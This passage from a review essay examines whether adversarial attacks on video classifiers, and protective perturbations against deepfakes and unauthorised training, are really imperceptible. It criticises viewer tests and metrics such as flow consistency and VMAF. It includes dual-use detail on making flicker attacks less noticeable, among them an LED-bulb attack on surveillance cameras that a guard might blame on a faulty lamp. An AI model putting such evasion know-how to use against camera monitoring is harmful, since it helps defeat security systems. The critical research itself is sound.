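The attack penalises the square of each shift and of each change between frames. It also penalises sudden spikes, using the second difference δ(t + 1, c) − 2δ(t, c) + δ(t − 1, c). To compare the penalties, Pony and colleagues attacked one clip of a juggler twice. Minimising only thickness gave a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%, while minimising only roughness gave a thickness of 7.45% and a roughness of 2.20%. They judged the second flicker less noticeable, although its average shift was two and a half times as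 large. This is their own impression of one clip, chosen because it was hard to attack, but it suggests that a smaller change can be easier to see if it varies faster.

The flicker has to be much stronger when it must work on many videos. These are the results against I3D, with the averages converted to the pixel scale in brackets:

| Flicker designed for | Fooling rate | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
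| One video | 100% | 1.0% (2.6) | 0.8% (2.1) |
| One class of actions | 90.2% | 13.0% (33) | 10.6% (27) |
| Any video | 93.0% | 15.5% (40) | 15.7% (40) |
| Any video, from any starting frame | 83.1% | 18.0% (46) | 14.0% (36) |

With an L∞ limit of 5%, or about 13 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the universal flicker fooled I3D only 26.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for random flicker between the same extremes. The usual budgets of 8 to 16 are therefore too small for this attack to work reliably on unknown videos.

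Even the flicker made for one video may be visible. If it alternated by 2.6 in each direction, its contrast on mid-grey would be about 4%, well above the threshold for seeing flicker at the most visible rates. This agrees with the viewer test, but Hwang and colleagues do not give the strength of the flicker they used, so their test doesn't show how weak flicker must be for viewers to miss it.

Pony and colleagues also produced the flicker in a real room, using a coloured LED bulb controlled over wifi. They set the bulb to about half its maximum brightness so that the attack could both raise and lower the light. For the version designed for any scene and any starting frame, they state that "the pattern is visible to the human observer". They suggest using it where nobody is watching, or where people would see the flicker without connecting it with an attack. A guard who noticed it, for example,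 might well blame a faulty lamp.

### Natural, real or better-looking

Several later video attacks were tested on viewers, but the tests did not measure whether viewers could detect the attack. *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (2024) fools classifiers by placing a decorated logo in the picture. Viewers rated how natural 15 clean and 15 attacked videos looked, without knowing which was which. On one dataset, a larger share of the attacked videos than of the clean ones received a score of 4. People are used to logos on videos, so they can see one clearly and still find the video natural.

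In another part of the study, viewers saw the clean and attacked versions of a video together and knew which was which. They judged only whether the attack affected the video's meaning.

*LocalStyleFool* (2024) attacks a video by repainting parts of it in a different visual style. Viewers compared clean videos with attacked versions and judged which were real. The clean videos received 37.1% of the votes and the attacked ones 34.0%, while nearly 30% of viewers considered both real. Among those who picked one, about 48% picked the attacked video, which is close to chance. The paper presents this as a sign of high stealthiness. But viewers could have seen every difference between the two versions and still not known which was the original, because a repainted jacket looks like a jacket of another colour.

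*IOI* (2024) attacks programs that score the quality of images and videos. Its test was far larger, with 8,220 answers from 685 people after the exclusion of 200 who failed the control questions. Each pair showed the same video altered by two different attacks, and participants chose the better-looking version or answered that they couldn't choose. The paper converts their choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring version A to version B is

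eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the scores of the two versions. Adding 5 to every score leaves all these chances the same, so the scores rank the attacks but have no fixed point at which a change becomes invisible. The best-ranked attack might be imperceptible, or merely less ugly than the others. The test also compressed all the videos before showing them, which may have removed or hidden some of the faint noise.

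### "Looks fake" and "looks changed"

The same issue affects a recent test of a defence against deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced or animated a person's face. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes TaintedPixels, a method that adds a faint striped pattern to a video before its owner publishes it. The pattern should be inconspicuous in the published video but cause obvious discoloration if someone runs the video through face-manipulation software.

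The method changes only blue values, because people are less sensitive to small changes in blue. It puts most of the pattern on finely textured parts of the face and limits visible stripes, the overall colour cast and the average LPIPS distance across frames. It also has an L∞ limit, but the paper doesn't give its value. The reported PSNR of 30.5 decibels corresponds to a root mean square change of about 7.6 across all colour values. Since red and green stay the same, the change in blue alone would be about 13, if the PSNR covers all three channels as usual.

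Forty people recruited online watched videos drawn from a set of 400, in random order, and answered whether each seemed suspicious or fake:

| Type of video | Judged suspicious or fake |
|---|---|
| Clean original | 0.80% |
| Protected original | 3.26% |
| Deepfake made from a clean original | 56.71% |
| Deepfake made from a protected original | 90.72% |

The defence clearly made deepfakes easier for people to recognise. Hu and colleagues conclude from the first two rows, which are the ones relevant to the pattern's visibility, that the pattern does "not noticeably affect visual quality". But they asked viewers whether the videos were fake, which doesn't measure quality or whether viewers could see the pattern. A viewer could notice faint stripes on a cheek, blame a poor camera or heavy compression, and correctly answer that the video was not fake. It is still the right question for someone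 who posts protected videos of herself, because she mainly needs other people to accept them as genuine.

The mix of videos probably lowered the figure further. Half of the videos were deepfakes, many with purple or yellow patches on the face. A faintly striped original would look harmless next to these. A test that mixed only clean and protected videos, and asked whether the picture had been altered, could give a much higher rate.

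Even with this lenient question, people called protected videos suspicious about four times as often as clean ones. This is a d′ of about 0.6, though at such low rates a few careless answers could change the estimate a lot. The pattern rarely made viewers suspicious, but the result doesn't show that it was imperceptible.

### Computed measures of consistency

Other papers on video attacks measure how steady the picture or the perturbation is over time. They use optical flow, an estimate of how far each point moves between two frames. With this estimate, a program can warp the earlier frame to line up its objects with those in the later one. Subtracting the warped frame from the later frame removes most of the ordinary motion and leaves the flicker.

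*FeatureFool* applies this to the attacked video as a whole. For two frames x_t and x_m, it computes

E(x_t, x_m) = average of O × |x_t − W(x_m)|

Here W is the warp, and O excludes points where the flow estimate is unreliable, such as places hidden in one of the frames. The temporal inconsistency of a clip with T frames compares each frame with the first frame and with the one just before it:

TI = 1 / (2(T − 1)) × Σ [E(x_t, x₁) + E(x_t, x_t₋₁)], summed from t = 2 to T

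A lower value means a steadier video. The method comes from Ruder and colleagues, who minimised a similar quantity to keep frames stable when transferring painting styles to videos.

Zhang and colleagues apply the warp to the perturbation δ alone. Their measure, normalised flow consistency, is

NFC = 1 − ‖W(δ_t₋₁) − δ_t‖₂ / ‖δ_t‖₂

The score equals 1 when the perturbation moves exactly with the scene. Their attack scored 0.84, against −0.53 for random noise, −4.07 for AnyAttack and −5.99 for GCMA. They interpret a negative score as a perturbation that moves against the content of the video, but the formula doesn't support this. Noise drawn separately for each frame has no direction of movement, yet it should score about 1 − √2, or −0.41. If a perturbation is equally strong in every frame, its score can hardly fall below −1, the value when all the signs reverse. Scores of −4 and −6 imply that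 the perturbation was much weaker in some frames than in the frames before them.

Neither measure tells a faint steady pattern from a strong one. Suppose that a 16-frame clip shows a motionless scene, that the flow estimate is perfect and that no values are clipped:

| Perturbation | TI (pixel scale) | NFC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern of ±10 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed pattern of ±50 | 0 | 1 |
| Pattern of ±10 that reverses at every frame | 15.3 | −1 |
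| Pattern of ±1 that reverses at every frame | 1.5 | −1 |

Both measures give a perfect score to a pattern of ±50 that would be obvious on any screen. NFC also gives a flicker of ±1 its worst score for reversals, because it divides by the size of the perturbation. When the scene moves, both measures detect that a fixed pattern no longer lines up with it. They are therefore useful for finding patterns that jump about, or that stay put while the scene moves, but a good score doesn't show that a perturbation is invisible.

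The published scores are also hard to interpret. *FeatureFool* reports values between 3.2 and 4.3, lower than those of four other attacks, and describes its attack as barely perceptible. It gives no values for the clean videos, which would not score exactly zero either, because flow estimates are imperfect and cameras produce noise. Neither formula is fitted to human judgements, and neither paper compares its scores with viewers' ratings, so the value at which people begin to notice a change is unknown for both measures.

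VMAF, a score developed by Netflix, has a better basis, since its designers fitted it to viewers' ratings of video quality. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, use it to evaluate perturbations that stop others from training a video generator to imitate a person. They gave every method the same L∞ budget of 0.1, which is 25.5 on the pixel scale if their colour values run from 0 to 1, or about 13 if they run from −1 to 1. On a dataset of talking faces, the average scores were:

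| Video | VMAF |
|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2 |
| Random noise | 92.7 |
| Their method, TC-UAP | 82.8 |
| PhotoGuard | 80.9 |
| Mist | 74.6 |
| IDProtector | 52.5 |

Huang and colleagues call their perturbation imperceptible because it had a higher VMAF score than the three competing methods, though it scored well below random noise of the same budget. Scores ranged from 52.5 to 92.7 within a single budget, which is consistent with the comparison of four attacks on still images. But VMAF's designers fitted it mainly to compressed and rescaled videos, and it predicts quality ratings rather than detection rates.

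According to the same paper, steady perturbations also give attackers an advantage unrelated to viewers, which is that they can survive filtering. A perturbation computed separately for each video, with no requirement of steadiness, protected people's faces almost completely. The protection largely disappeared after a simple filter blended neighbouring frames, because changes that differ from frame to frame tend to cancel out. TC-UAP, which favours similar changes in successive frames, survived the filters.

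The human eye also blends light over short periods, so it can average out fine noise that changes at every frame. It cannot do this with a steady pattern, but a steady pattern does not flicker. Keeping a perturbation the same across frames could therefore make it harder to see if it is coarse and easier to see if it is fine.

### A moderate change in every frame

Attacks on video commonly use budgets of 8 to 16 on every frame, but none of these viewer tests measured how often people detect perturbations of that size. Li and colleagues used a budget of 10 and judged the result from example frames. Zhang and colleagues used 16 and measured flow consistency. *FeatureFool* produces videos with a PSNR of about 29 decibels, which corresponds to a root mean square change of about 9. It supports its claim of imperceptibility with computed scores and pictures.

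The closest evidence for a still camera comes from the still-image part of the test by Hwang and colleagues. If nothing in a scene moves and the same pattern covers every frame, the video looks much like a single altered picture. People found such pictures fairly easy to detect at the larger budgets after two seconds, and a guard watching the video has far longer. In a quiet corridor, viewers would therefore probably see many fixed patterns with a budget of 16 and some with a budget of 8.

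Predictions of what viewers will notice are less certain when the scene moves, because movement can mask a pattern or make it stand out, and when the pattern changes from frame to frame. Results from the flickering attack and TaintedPixels don't resolve this uncertainty. The flickering attack is easily detected, but it shifts the whole picture at once and contains no spatial pattern. The stripes in TaintedPixels may be of similar strength, but they affect only blue values, and viewers in that study judged whether a video was fake.

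Hwang and colleagues' procedure could fill this gap with few changes. Researchers could apply budgets of 8, 10 and 16 to every frame, compare fixed patterns with changing ones, and include both quiet and busy scenes. They would also need to use many more source videos and identical pairs, show clips longer than three seconds, and report the screen size, viewing distance and frame rate.
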